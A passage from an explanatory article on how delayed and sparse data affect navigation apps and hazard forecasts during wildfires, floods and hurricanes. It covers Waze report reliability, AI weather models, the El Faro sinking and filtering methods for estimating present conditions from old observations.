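In a hypothetical example, a driver can take a crowded main road in 40 minutes or a 6 km canyon road that normally takes 10. When the canyon's residents start to evacuate, their cars slow to 6 km an hour. The canyon route now takes an hour, so the app avoids it. Once the residents have left, the app receives no speed data from phones on the canyon road. It goes back to the normal 10-minute estimate and starts sending drivers into the canyon as the fire arrives.

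During the 2025 Palisades Fire, traffic through Temescal Canyon slowed to 9 mph about two hours after the first report of smoke, and later to 6 mph. At 3:15 p.m., traffic on part of Sunset Boulevard stopped completely, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups* (2026), which used vehicle location data. Some people abandoned their cars and fled on foot. The speed data showed the traffic jam but not its cause, and an app using only that data would have directed drivers toward emptier streets.

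Reports also become scarce as people leave. Suppose 300 app users an hour normally drive the canyon road and one in 50 would report a blockage, producing six reports an hour. If only five users an hour drive it after the evacuation, the same blockage would produce an average of one report every ten hours. If half of those users have no phone signal, the average would drop to one report every 20 hours.

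Half an hour without a report is therefore stronger evidence that a road is open when traffic is normal than when the area has been evacuated. If reports arrive at random, a blocked road with normal traffic has about a 5 percent chance of producing none in that time, while the evacuated road has a 95 percent chance. Suppose other evidence gives an even chance that the road is blocked. Half an hour without a report lowers that chance to about 5 percent on the busy road, but only to 49 percent on the evacuated one. A router that assumes both roads are open because neither has produced a report is making a serious error on the evacuated road.

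One remedy is to compare the number of phones on a road with the usual number for that hour. Five phones may be normal at 3 a.m. but are a warning sign when the usual number is 300. The comparison can't show whether a fire, a holiday or a closure farther back has emptied the road, but the app can at least stop treating the historical speed as current.

*Assessing The Spatially Heterogeneous Transportation Impacts of Recurrent Flooding* (2024), a study of the area around Hampton Roads, Virginia, discarded Waze flood reports more than 50 meters from a traffic jam. This filter removes some mistaken reports, but it would also remove a correct report from a street that all other drivers were avoiding.

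### How early the reports arrive

Waze reports often arrive before official records of the same event, usually by a few minutes. The U.S. Department of Transportation summarizes a comparison of Waze with state transportation agencies in Florida, California and Virginia. Waze reports came 3 minutes earlier for crashes, 14 minutes earlier for disabled vehicles on freeways and 16 minutes earlier for those on smaller main roads.

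A study of California crashes in summer 2018 compared 7,776 highway patrol reports with 406,559 Waze reports. Waze users reported crashes an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds before the highway patrol, according to UCLA. When several users reported the same crash, the first report came 4 minutes and 3 seconds earlier. *Evaluating the Reliability, Coverage, and Added Value of Crowdsourced Traffic Incident Reports* found that, in a year of data from Iowa, Waze reports came 9.8 minutes earlier than those from a source based on vehicle speeds and covered 43.2 percent of the state's crash and congestion records.

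Researchers can calculate a lead only for events that appear in both sources. In the three-state comparison, the agencies' logs contained 40 percent of the crashes that Waze users reported on freeways and 12 percent of those on smaller main roads. The other reported crashes could be false reports or real crashes that the agencies missed. These studies cover crashes and breakdowns that other drivers usually pass within minutes, so the lead could disappear on an evacuated road, where few drivers are left to report anything.

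### How many reports are true

The main study of flood reports, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Crowdsourced Flood Incident Reports using Waze Data* (Praharaj, Zahura and colleagues, 2021), examined 697 Waze reports from Norfolk, Virginia, between August 2017 and December 2018. Nobody had checked each location at the time, so the researchers built a statistical model to predict whether a place was flooded. Its inputs included rainfall, tide, elevation, time of day and distance to other flood reports.

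The researchers trained and tested their model on 140 cases. Half were floods that city employees had recorded and that a detailed water model confirmed. The other half were randomly chosen places and times with no recorded flood. In a test on 42 of the cases, the trained model correctly identified 16 of 20 floods and all 22 non-floods, an accuracy of 90.5 percent. It then classed 502 of the 697 Waze reports, or 72 percent, as trustworthy.

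That 72 percent is a prediction and may be too low. If the model misses one flood in five, as it did in the test, and never accepts a false report, the 502 accepted reports imply about 628 real floods, or 90 percent of all the reports. But the test can't show how well the model rejects false reports, because its non-floods were random places. A driver who reports a flood by mistake has probably seen a large puddle in a low spot during rain, which is much harder to tell from a flood. The researchers also chose the model's cutoff using results from the same 42 cases, which tends to make the accuracy look better than it would be on new cases.

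The Norfolk model is more likely to accept reports that have others nearby. Of the reports it rejected, 39 percent were the only one in their part of the day, compared with 8 percent of those it accepted. Lone reports may well be wrong more often in normal traffic, but after an evacuation, a lone report may be all that an app receives.

Accuracy also depends on how common the hazard is. *Evaluation of Crowdsourced Data on Unplowed Roads* (Goodall, 2023) compared 853 Waze reports from Virginia with weather records and found that 81 percent were near known snow. The share was 99 percent (519 of 523) on the day of the winter's only significant storm and 52 percent on all other days combined. False reports arrived at a steady rate of about two a day, so they made up a large share of the feed on quiet days and almost none of it during the storm. Nearby snow doesn't prove that the road was unplowed,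 so the true accuracy may be lower.

Goodall also tested whether asking residents for reports would produce more of them. Virginia's transportation department messaged 395 residents of one neighborhood during a snowfall in January 2021 and got no reports from the neighborhood. The snow was light and it was a Sunday, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a major storm, but it shows that a lack of reports from a residential street can simply mean that nobody used the app.

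*Developing a Prediction Model for Real-Time Incident Detection* (2025) found a much lower figure for crashes. Only 15.6 percent of 119,481 Waze crash alerts in New Jersey matched a crash in police records within about a quarter of a mile and one hour. The other alerts were labeled false, but police often don't record minor crashes, so many could have been correct.

The New Jersey researchers also trained a program to predict which alerts would match a crash. It was right 82.5 percent of the time on data they had balanced to contain equal numbers of matched and unmatched alerts. In the real feed, a program that rejected every alert would be right 84.4 percent of the time but would identify none of the matches. If the trained program made errors at the same rate on both kinds of alert, only about 47 percent of the alerts it accepted from the real feed would match a crash.

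### Publishing a report or waiting for confirmation

A navigation app that publishes the first report of a flood may mark a dry road as closed, but waiting for a second report may send more cars into the water. The app can use Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives, to calculate how much each report should count.

Suppose one in 50 drivers who reach a flooded road reports it, and one in 1,000 drivers on a dry road reports a flood by mistake. A report is then 20 times as likely if the road is flooded, so each independent report multiplies the odds of a flood by 20. A 5 percent chance of a flood before any report means odds of 1 to 19. One report raises the odds to 20 to 19, or a 51 percent chance. The table compares this with an ordinary day, when the chance starts at 0.1 percent.

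| Reports | Chance of a flood on an ordinary day | Chance of a flood in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 5% |
| One | 2% | 51% |
| Two | 29% | 95% |
| Three | 89% | 99.8% |

If an app always closes a road after two flood reports, most of those closures will be wrong on an ordinary day. In heavy rain, waiting for a second report may be too strict, because one report already makes a flood more likely than not. A better rule would set a probability at which to act and let the required number of reports vary with the weather. *Emergency Incident Detection from Crowdsourced Waze Data using Bayesian Information Fusion* (2020) applies this approach to crashes in Nashville, Tennessee. The program groups nearby reports, calculates the chance of a real incident, and either sends an alert if that chance passes a threshold or keeps collecting reports.

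The effect of waiting for a second report depends on traffic. On the canyon road with 300 users an hour, the second report of a flood arrives about ten minutes after the first on average, and about 50 more users reach the water in the meantime. The chance of at least two reports within half an hour is 80 percent on that road but about one in 800 on the evacuated road, so a rule requiring two reports would almost never close the evacuated road in time.

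Drivers who pass without reporting a flood are also evidence that the road is clear. When one driver reports a flood in heavy rain, the chance that the road is flooded is 51 percent if nobody else drove it, but about 13 percent if 100 others passed without reporting one. A lone report should therefore carry more weight on an empty road than on a busy one, although a filter that looks for agreement between drivers would give it less.

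The calculation assumes that the reports are independent. But two drivers may mistake the same puddle for a flood, or the second may repeat a warning already on the screen. If the second report multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 20, the probability of a flood after two reports in heavy rain is 76 percent rather than 95.

An app can also respond in stages, showing an unconfirmed warning after the first report and marking the road closed later. Waze similarly shows hazards quickly but holds back closures. But a hazard warning doesn't always change the route, as LAist noted in 2017. The driver may see a flood warning on a road that the app is still recommending.

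### False reports and reports that last too long

Waze gives each report a reliability score based on the reporting user's rank and other drivers' reactions. Users gain rank by driving and editing maps. In the New Jersey study, the odds that an alert matched a police record were 42 percent higher for fifth-rank users than for lowest-rank users. An app therefore has some reason to trust a single report from an experienced user. However, *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (Gheyas, Asghar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ground truth often cannot be observed in real time, so a system may have to rank its contributors without knowing who was right.

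Counting confirmations doesn't stop every deliberate false report, because one person may control several devices. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) examines this problem. Waze therefore also checks closures against traffic. It says a closure ends when its servers detect traffic on the road again, so a prankster can't close a busy street for long.

The same check could reopen a road that is still dangerous. Cars on a closed street may belong to firefighters or fleeing residents, and an inaccurate GPS position can place a car on the wrong street. Wazeopedia, the guide for Waze's map editors, describes a setting that prevents detected traffic from reopening a closed segment. The setting also stops Waze from using live traffic data there, according to Waze's *Create and Manage Crisis Events & Road Closures*, so the editor must remember to remove the closure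 when it is no longer needed.

Navigation apps usually remove old reports automatically. Goodall notes that Waze generally clears reports of unplowed roads after 30 minutes unless other users confirm or deny them. Such a limit works well on a busy road, where passing drivers can renew a report. But a flood in Norfolk can last several hours. Under a 30-minute limit, the warning would disappear while the road was still flooded if everyone had left the area. A longer limit would keep more warnings about roads that had already drained. Apps should instead lower their confidence in a report gradually, at a rate that suits the hazard.

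### Crisis features in the apps today

Google Maps now has some of the features that were missing in 2017. Google says an alert can appear when a driver selects a route that enters an area affected by a crisis. Users can report closures from the same alert. A wildfire layer combines official data with an AI model that tracks fires from satellite images, and the layer shades less certain areas yellow.

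The alert would have warned the reporter in Bel-Air if Google's data had included the fire by midmorning. But Google describes only a warning, not a guarantee that the route will avoid the fire. It also cautions that a fire's actual outline may be several miles from the one on the map. If the map is off by three miles (about 5 km), a front moving at 3 km an hour could arrive more than an hour and a half sooner than the map suggests.

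Waze relies more on people. During a crisis, agencies and volunteer editors can group closures into an event, which appears on its public map after Waze staff approve it. This review reduces mistakes but delays publication. Apple Maps also accepts drivers' reports of crashes and hazards. Its directions didn't mention the fires either in the 2017 USA Today comparison.

Automatic feeds can remove some of the manual steps. In October 2021, Norfolk connected flood estimates from the company FloodMapp to Waze. Two people drove around the city for an hour and saw the warnings appear in the app, including one at a flooded street, according to FloodMapp's *Realtime flood data integrated with WAZE now live in Norfolk* (2021). The drive showed that the connection worked, but it was too short to measure how many floods the system missed or how many dry streets it flagged.

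Researchers at Rice University have combined traffic alerts, cameras and vehicle speeds to predict whether a road is flooded, without a large investment in new sensors, according to AIhub's *Developing a system for real time sensing of flooded roads* (2024). Cameras are especially useful on empty streets because they can show flooding when no one is driving past. To test whether such a system makes navigation safer, researchers could request routes every few minutes during a real flood or fire, compare them with a timed record of which roads were dangerous, and count both the routes that led into danger and the detours around safe roads.

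## Hurricane forecasts and road closures

Forecasters can often predict a hurricane's path several days ahead, far earlier than they can warn of a flash flood or wildfire. But they update the full forecast only every six hours, and a road under the storm can flood within minutes. A navigation app therefore needs the forecast to anticipate danger and much newer information to choose a route.

### The six-hour cycle

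The US National Hurricane Center forecasts storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), each forecast starts from the storm's position at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 or 18:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time), and the agency publishes it three hours later. Each forecast gives the expected position of the storm's center and its top wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead.

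In the formula for data age, the latency d is three hours and the interval T is six hours. The observed position is three hours old when the forecast comes out and nine hours old just before the next one. A hurricane moving at 15 mph travels 135 miles in nine hours, so a program that shows the storm at its last observed position could be off by that much. Using the forecast position for the current hour avoids most of this error. In the 2025 Atlantic season, official 12-hour forecasts of the storm's center were off by an average of 23 miles.

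While coastal watches or warnings are in effect, the National Hurricane Center (2023) adds an intermediate advisory halfway between the regular ones. It can also issue a special advisory at any time if the storm changes unexpectedly. The National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Forecast Center Products* (2024) lets forecasters issue US coastal watches and warnings in an intermediate advisory, so a new warning doesn't have to wait for the next full forecast.

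Intermediate advisories don't update the forecast cone, according to the television station WCNC. The cone shows where the storm's center will probably go. Forecasters draw it from circles large enough to contain two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle has a radius of 230 miles at five days, 45 miles at one day and 18 miles at three hours. Even the three-hour circle is too large to distinguish one road from another. The cone also covers only the path of the center, and rain can flood roads far outside it.

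### From observation to forecast

Crews from the Air Force Reserve's 53rd Weather Reconnaissance Squadron and from NOAA fly into hurricanes, according to the federal operations plan published by ICAMS (2020), a council of US weather agencies. They measure wind and pressure and drop instruments that send back readings as they fall. Between flights, forecasters estimate the storm's strength from satellite images. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track forecasts were more accurate when US watches and warnings were in effect, which they attributed to the additional observations, including those from aircraft.

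A computer model also needs data on the atmosphere around the storm, because the winds there steer it. Weather centers combine millions of observations with a recent forecast to produce an *analysis*, an estimate of conditions at every point on a grid. The model then calculates how the weather will develop from those conditions.

For the cycle that starts at 12:00, the Hurricane Center publishes its forecast at 15:00, but the main US global model, the GFS, doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. Forecasters instead take the 06:00 run and shift it so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position and strength at 12:00.

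The shift corrects where the storm starts, but the predicted path still comes from a model run that began nine hours before publication. By 21:00, when the next forecast replaces it, that run is 15 hours old. If the 06:00 run is missing, the center's rules allow forecasters to use the 00:00 run, which would be 21 hours old by then.

### What AI weather models speed up

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how conditions usually develop, so they can skip most of the physics calculations. The model described in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) computes a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on a single AI chip. But most AI models start from the same analyses as physics-based models, so they have to wait until those analyses are ready.

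*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the delay in the global analyses that weather centers produce every six hours. Each analysis includes observations made up to three hours after its nominal time, and producing and publishing it takes another three hours. The newest analysis is therefore six hours old when it arrives and 12 hours old just before the next one replaces it. Cutting the time needed to compute a forecast from an hour to a minute would reduce the maximum age of the data behind it from 13 hours to about 12.

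For WeatherNext 2, an earlier version of the model, Google aims to deliver the run that starts from 12:00 conditions at 18:50, almost three hours after the GFS run for the same time. The AI model computes much faster than GFS, but its forecast reaches users of Google's data service later because the European analysis it starts from arrives later.

WeatherNext 3, which Google launched in September 2026, reduces this delay by adding satellite images to the analysis. An hourly mosaic of geostationary satellite images reaches the model in about an hour. In an example from Rasp and colleagues, a run prepared at 14:00 uses images from 08:00 through 13:00. The newest analysis is from 06:00, so the model uses a physics-based forecast from that analysis to fill in conditions at 08:00.

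Google labels this the 08:00 run and aims to deliver it at 15:10, seven hours and ten minutes later. A user who looked only at the label would think the data was more than seven hours old. But by then the newest image is two hours and ten minutes old and the newest full analysis is more than nine hours old, so a single timestamp can't show the age of all the inputs.

The hourly updates improved forecasts mainly at short range, especially for rain, which changes quickly. The runs between the main six-hourly runs predict surface conditions for the next 48 hours. Google warns users never to rely on the model as their only source when lives or property are at risk.

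Satellite images can also improve hurricane forecasts directly. *TC-Next* (Wang, Chen and Luo, 2026) describes a model that adds infrared images of the storm to another AI model's weather forecast. Removing the images increased track errors at every lead time from 6 to 24 hours. The model still depends on that forecast, so it corrects an old starting point without replacing it.

Other researchers are trying to eliminate the analysis by training models to predict future observations from past ones. Rasp and colleagues describe the results as promising, but most global models of this kind are either not in regular operation or less detailed than conventional models.

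### Track and wind errors in 2025 and 2026

The Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time forecasting in 2025. The table gives average forecast errors for the Atlantic that year, converted to miles and miles per hour from Cangialosi and colleagues' figures. "DeepMind" is the average of many forecasts by Google DeepMind's model.

| Lead time | Official track error | DeepMind track error | GFS track error | Official wind error | DeepMind wind error |
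|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 miles | 30 miles | 53 miles | 11 mph | 11 mph |
| 2 days | 57 miles | 48 miles | 91 miles | 15 mph | 14 mph |
| 3 days | 94 miles | 77 miles | 148 miles | 17 mph | 17 mph |
| 5 days | 194 miles | 199 miles | 417 miles | 23 mph | 25 mph |

DeepMind's track forecasts were 18 percent more accurate than the official ones at three days and slightly less accurate at five. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's advantage was largest at long range, and its average five-day error was 100 miles, compared with 129 for the official forecasts. The comparison includes only forecasts that the center could use on time, with older runs shifted forward where necessary, so the scores reflect the effect of delay.

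The five-day Atlantic figures come from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storms, so the small difference at that range means little. The official forecasts also weren't independent of DeepMind's, because the center's forecasters could consult the model.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and its tests. According to Google DeepMind, the model's three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. This one-day gain, made without newer data, explains how a model that starts from an analysis up to 12 hours old can still outperform its competitors.

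DeepMind kept its lead in 2026, according to preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Through September 6, DeepMind's track errors were up to 30 percent smaller than the official ones at five days, and its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. A weighted blend of several models that corrects for their known biases predicted wind best.

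These figures mainly reflect the Pacific. The Atlantic had only one hurricane all season, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and it formed in October. The eastern Pacific had ten, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026).

Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida, on October 9 as a Category 2 hurricane. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports an analysis by the company HurriLab, which found that three days before landfall, DeepMind had predicted its timing to within a few hours. The physics-based European and American ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts, put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. HurriLab's founder is a coauthor of the DeepMind paper and previously led the Hurricane Center's adoption of AI models, so an independent check would be useful.

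A 24-hour error in the predicted landfall time matters more for an evacuation than the hours a forecast spends waiting for data. Suppose a city needs 36 hours to evacuate and starts 36 hours before the predicted landfall. If the storm arrives a day early, the city has only 12 hours. Later forecasts would probably correct some of the error, but officials couldn't recover the hours lost before the correction.

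In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran an AI model that predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based model but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A likely reason is that an analysis spreads a hurricane's small, violent core over its grid, so a model trained only on analyses learns winds that are too weak. DeepMind's developers trained their model on historical records of nearly 5,000 storms as well as analyses.

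ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a fix that cut the model's wind error on 2025 storms by about two-thirds, to around 13 mph. Lowry notes that the fix so far applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble, which professional forecasters find more useful.

New AI forecasts can also differ sharply from the ones before them. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii's westernmost main islands in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors, but its early ones shifted much more than the official ones. The Hurricane Center adjusts its forecasts gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy so that officials don't start and cancel evacuations every six hours. In effect, this adds a small delay, until the Center can tell a real change from a temporary one.

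### When a storm strengthens overnight

*Rapid intensification* means a storm's top winds increase by at least 35 mph in 24 hours. At that minimum rate, a wind reading nine hours old is about 13 mph too low. This error is smaller than the average error of a two-day forecast, so the delay alone isn't serious.

Some storms strengthen much faster. In October 2023, Hurricane Otis's winds increased by more than 100 mph in 24 hours, and it struck Acapulco, Mexico, as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category. At that average rate, a nine-hour-old wind reading would be at least 37 mph too low, enough to understate a hurricane by at least one category. Forecasts the day before had predicted a far weaker storm. Newer observations could have shown the strengthening sooner, but residents also needed a forecast of it before it began.

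Forecasters did much better with Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Five days before it hit Jamaica, the Hurricane Center predicted that it would strengthen rapidly to Category 4, according to NOAA. The next day's forecast of its position at landfall was off by only 13 miles. Melissa struck as a Category 5, stronger than predicted, but people knew days ahead that a very dangerous hurricane was coming, so a few hours of data delay mattered much less than with Otis.

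Google DeepMind says that its model helped the center predict Melissa's rapid intensification. NOAA's slides show that it was the best available model for predicting the storm's track, and about as good as the official forecast or slightly better. They don't show how much it influenced forecasters' decisions.

Melissa alone doesn't show that AI has solved the problem. Before reaching southern Mexico in June 2025, Hurricane Erick strengthened much more than the center had forecast. DeepMind's 2025 scores for the eastern Pacific don't include Erick because the model wasn't available for the season's first five storms. In the Atlantic, about 10 percent of the year's forecasts involved rapid intensification, and the center missed its accuracy target for two-day wind forecasts. From 2023 to 2025, its forecasters still detected more cases of rapid intensification than the models available to them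 in real time.

The speed of AI models may help most with such rare events, because forecasters can run many more scenarios. DeepMind's system produced 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If an outcome has a 1 percent chance, the probability that it appears at least once in 50 independent scenarios is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39.

An outcome with a 1% chance would appear about ten times on average in 1,000 scenarios, and almost certainly at least once. Running more scenarios helps only if the model gives rare outcomes roughly the right probability. If it gives a storm like Hurricane Otis zero probability, more scenarios won't produce one.

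### El Faro

On October 1, 2015, the cargo ship *El Faro* sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin, on its way from Florida to Puerto Rico. All 33 people aboard died. The captain, Michael Davidson, had tracked the storm mainly with the Bon Voyage System, a commercial program that displays weather forecasts as maps. Bon Voyage was decision software rather than AI, but it had the same weakness as an AI system that receives old data.

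The ship had two main sources of storm information. A satellite service called Sat-C sent the Hurricane Center's forecasts to the bridge as text, with little delay. The Bon Voyage System emailed its maps to the captain. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the storm data in those emails typically lagged other sources by six hours, and that more time passed before the captain downloaded each file.

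The captain downloaded the last file at 4:45 a.m. on the day of the sinking, 5 hours and 41 minutes after it became available, according to Soundings' *Data recorder reveals El Faro's final hours*. The storm data in these files typically lagged six hours behind other sources, so the same data would have been available elsewhere 11 hours and 41 minutes before the download. The Hurricane Center's forecasts start from the storm's position three hours before publication, so the observation behind the map could have been almost 15 hours old. At 5:03 a.m., the captain complained of conflicting reports about the storm's position, which is what comparing an old map with a new text bulletin would show.

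Investigators concluded from the captain's decisions and recorded comments that he didn't know about the built-in delay, according to Claims Journal (2017). The map was easier to read than the list of coordinates, but its data was older.

Newer data might not have saved the ship, because even a fresh forecast would have been wrong about Joaquin's path. On September 30, the captain and chief mate turned south to get farther from the storm, but it moved farther south than forecasters had predicted, as NTSB board member Weener (2018) told a House committee.

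The captain's crew also warned him, but he dismissed several requests from his mates to take a slower, safer route. The NTSB attributed the sinking to his failure to avoid the hurricane "despite numerous opportunities" and to poor oversight by the ship's operator, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB releases final report on El Faro investigation*. The agency found no fault with his decision to leave port, CBS News reported. The old data probably made the danger look smaller or farther away than it was, but the software alone can't explain the captain's decisions.

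### Roads during and after the storm

The Hurricane Center issues watches about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds or a storm surge, and warnings about 36 hours before. Families can use that time to leave. If they wait until the rain starts, they need to know whether a particular bridge is still passable, which hurricane forecasts don't include.

Roads can also stay dangerous long after a hurricane warning ends. In September 2018, rain from Hurricane Florence kept rivers in North Carolina rising for days after landfall, and floodwater closed parts of Interstates 40 and 95. Hurricane Helene came ashore in Florida in September 2024, and the next day flooding washed away part of Interstate 40 in the North Carolina mountains, hundreds of miles from where the storm made landfall. An app that removed its flood warnings when the hurricane warning ended could send drivers toward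 rivers that were still rising.

In a hypothetical example, floodwater destroys a mountain bridge at 2:00 a.m. and cuts the local phone service. A road crew finds the damage at 5:00 and enters the closure at 5:20. The app displays it four minutes later, at the upper end of the one to four minutes that Waze gives for such closures. News of the damage therefore takes 204 minutes to reach drivers. A faster connection between the agency and the app would save at most four of those minutes, while a sensor on the bridge could save most of the three hours before the crew arrives.

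After a hurricane, this delay can vary widely between roads. Crews may reach a coastal highway within minutes but need a day to reach a mountain valley where every approach has washed out. A measurement of how fast closures reach apps should therefore start when the road becomes impassable and include roads that crews were slow to find.

Navigation companies already have access to frequent weather forecasts. WeatherNext 3 supplies weather information in Google Maps, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). The announcement describes better rain forecasts for people planning a day or more ahead, but it doesn't mention changes to driving directions.

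A storm forecast could still improve those directions by changing how an app interprets drivers' reports, since a flood report is more likely to be true in heavy rain. Hours before the rain arrives, the app could use the hurricane forecast to raise its starting estimate of flooding on low-lying roads.

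## Estimating the present from old data

An old observation can still be useful if a system estimates what has changed since. For example, it can combine a 3:00 fire map with the fire's speed to estimate where the fire is at 6:00. Such an estimate of present conditions is called a nowcast, and it needs a margin of error that grows as the data get older.

### Moving a fire front forward

The simplest nowcast multiplies the hazard's speed by the age of the data. Suppose an aircraft located a fire front to within 0.4 km three hours ago, and the front moves at 2 km an hour, give or take 1. The front is now about 2 × 3 = 6 km beyond its mapped position, and the uncertainty about its speed makes that estimate uncertain by about 1 × 3 = 3 km either way.

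The original error of 0.4 km hardly matters by then, since adding it in full would raise the margin only from 3 km to 3.4 km. The error from uncertainty about speed exceeds the original error after 24 minutes. From then on, a better estimate of the fire's speed helps more than a sharper image of the front's earlier position.

The front could be 3 to 9 km beyond its mapped position, so it may already have crossed a road 8 km from that position. A program that moved the front forward by 6 km but kept the original margin of 0.4 km would show that road as safely beyond the front.

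How fast the margin grows depends on whether the errors in speed persist. If the speed estimate is too low all afternoon, the errors add up and the margin grows in proportion to the data's age, reaching 3 km after three hours. If the error changed independently every hour, some errors would cancel, and the margin after three hours would be about 1.7 km. A wrong wind forecast can stay wrong for hours, so the wider margin is safer.

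Projection also works only over short periods. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching* (Shaddy, Qin et al., 2026) reports that even the most sophisticated fire models differ significantly from real fires within one to two days.

### Predicting and correcting

A *Kalman filter* combines such projections with new observations by repeating two steps. In the prediction step, it moves the estimate forward in time and widens its margin of error. In the correction step, it moves the estimate toward the new observation, and moves it further when the observation is more certain than the prediction.

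In the fire example, the prediction after three hours is 6 km, give or take 3. A camera then places the front at 8 km, give or take 1. If both margins are standard deviations, the weight on the camera's observation is

3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9.

The estimate therefore moves nine-tenths of the way from 6 km to 8 km, to 7.8 km. The formula in *To Compute or not to Compute?* (2022) gives the new squared error by adding the reciprocals of the two squared errors and inverting the sum. The result is 0.9, and its square root gives a margin of about 0.95 km, slightly smaller than the camera's alone.

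The filter can update its speed estimate in the same step. A front that is further along than predicted has probably been moving faster, so the estimate rises from 2 to about 2.6 km an hour, and its margin shrinks from 1 to about 0.3. The next projection will be more accurate.

In an emergency, observations often arrive out of order. Suppose an aircraft mapped the front at 5 km, give or take 0.4 km, an hour before the camera observation, but the map arrives afterwards. A filter that treats the map as current will move its estimate of the front back to 5.4 km and shrink the margin of error to less than 0.4 km, so the estimate becomes badly wrong while appearing more certain.

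The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that applying a late measurement as if it were current distorts the uncertainty and can make the estimate jump. Instead, the filter should return to its saved state from the time of the measurement, apply the measurement, and recalculate forward with all later observations. If the front's speed is constant but uncertain, recalculating with the late map puts the front at 7.6 km, give or take 0.5 km, which is a better estimate than without the map, even though a newer observation arrived first.

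*Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes a working program for race cars that saves a snapshot after every update and rolls back to an earlier one when a late measurement arrives. Snapshots take up memory, so in practice filters ignore measurements that exceed a maximum delay, according to *On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023). A filter can also keep late measurements but give them less influence. The one in *Weighted Information Filtering, Smoothing, and Out-of-Sequence Measurement Processing* (2020) reduces a measurement's weight exponentially with its age.

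Some satellite detections take three hours to arrive, so a filter for a fire map may need several hours of saved history, while one for a robot may need only a second. The filter also needs the time of each observation, which the timestamp on an evacuation order doesn't give.

### How an "open" report fades

A road is either open or closed, so the system has to estimate a probability instead of a position. Let p0 be the chance that a report of an open road was wrong when someone made it, and let λ be the rate at which open roads close, in closures per hour. If that rate is constant, an open road stays open for a hours with probability e^(−λa). The road is open now only if the report was right and the road has stayed open since, which has a probability of (1 − p0)e^(−λa). The chance that it is now closed is therefore

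1 − (1 − p0)e^(−λa).

The table shows the result for a report with a 2 percent chance of being wrong at the start. The closure rates are hypothetical.

| Age of the "open" report | Dry day (λ = 0.001) | Heavy rain (λ = 0.2) | Flash flood (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 15 minutes | 2% | 7% | 24% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 20% | 64% |
| 3 hours | 2% | 46% | 95% |

A three-hour-old report that a road is open is almost as good as a new one on a dry day, but little better than a coin toss in heavy rain. An app that allows at most a 5 percent chance that the road is closed could use the report for 31 hours on the dry day, 9 minutes in heavy rain and less than 2 minutes in a flash flood. No single expiry time can suit all three conditions, and the right limit also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

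The closure rate has to reflect all the weather since the observation. If someone reports a road open at 5:00 and heavy rain starts at 6:00, the app should add one hour at the dry rate to one hour at the rainy rate. At 7:00, this gives a 20 percent chance that the road is closed. Using the dry rate for both hours would give 2 percent.

Developers can estimate the rate λ by counting how often similar roads closed in past storms with similar rainfall. They have few records of the most extreme storms, so their estimates of λ for those storms are uncertain.

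The formula also assumes that closed roads stay closed. That is reasonable for a few hours, but floodwater eventually drains. If closed roads reopen at a rate μ, the probability levels off at λ/(λ + μ) instead of approaching 100 percent. With the heavy-rain rate and one reopening every ten hours on average, it levels off at 67 percent. By then the estimate depends only on the weather and not on the original report.

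### Roads that close together

Suppose two roads lead out of a valley and each has a 20 percent chance of being closed. If the closures were independent, the chance that both roads were closed would be 4 percent. But both roads are in the same storm. Say the storm has a 20 percent chance of being severe, in which case each road has an 80 percent chance of closing. Otherwise, each has a 5 percent chance. Either road still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that both are closed is

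0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13.

A program that assumed the two road closures were independent would underestimate the risk of being trapped by a factor of more than three. It would also adjust its estimates too little after new reports. If a driver confirms that one road is closed, a severe storm is much more likely to have occurred, so the chance that the other road is closed rises from 20 to 65 percent. The program would leave it at 20 percent.

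The same assumption of independence can exaggerate the danger along a single route. If a road has ten low-water crossings, each with a 5 percent chance of flooding, the chance that at least one has flooded is about 40 percent if they flood independently but only 5 percent if they always flood together.

A better program estimates the storm's severity first and then the risk to each road. A single sensor can then improve the estimates for nearby roads without sensors. The program must also account for how water flows, because two roads close together on a map may lie on opposite sides of a ridge and drain into different creeks. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026) maps flash flood risk in Himachal Pradesh, India, with a graph neural network, a type of model that can relate places by their connections as well as by distance.

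### Many possible fires

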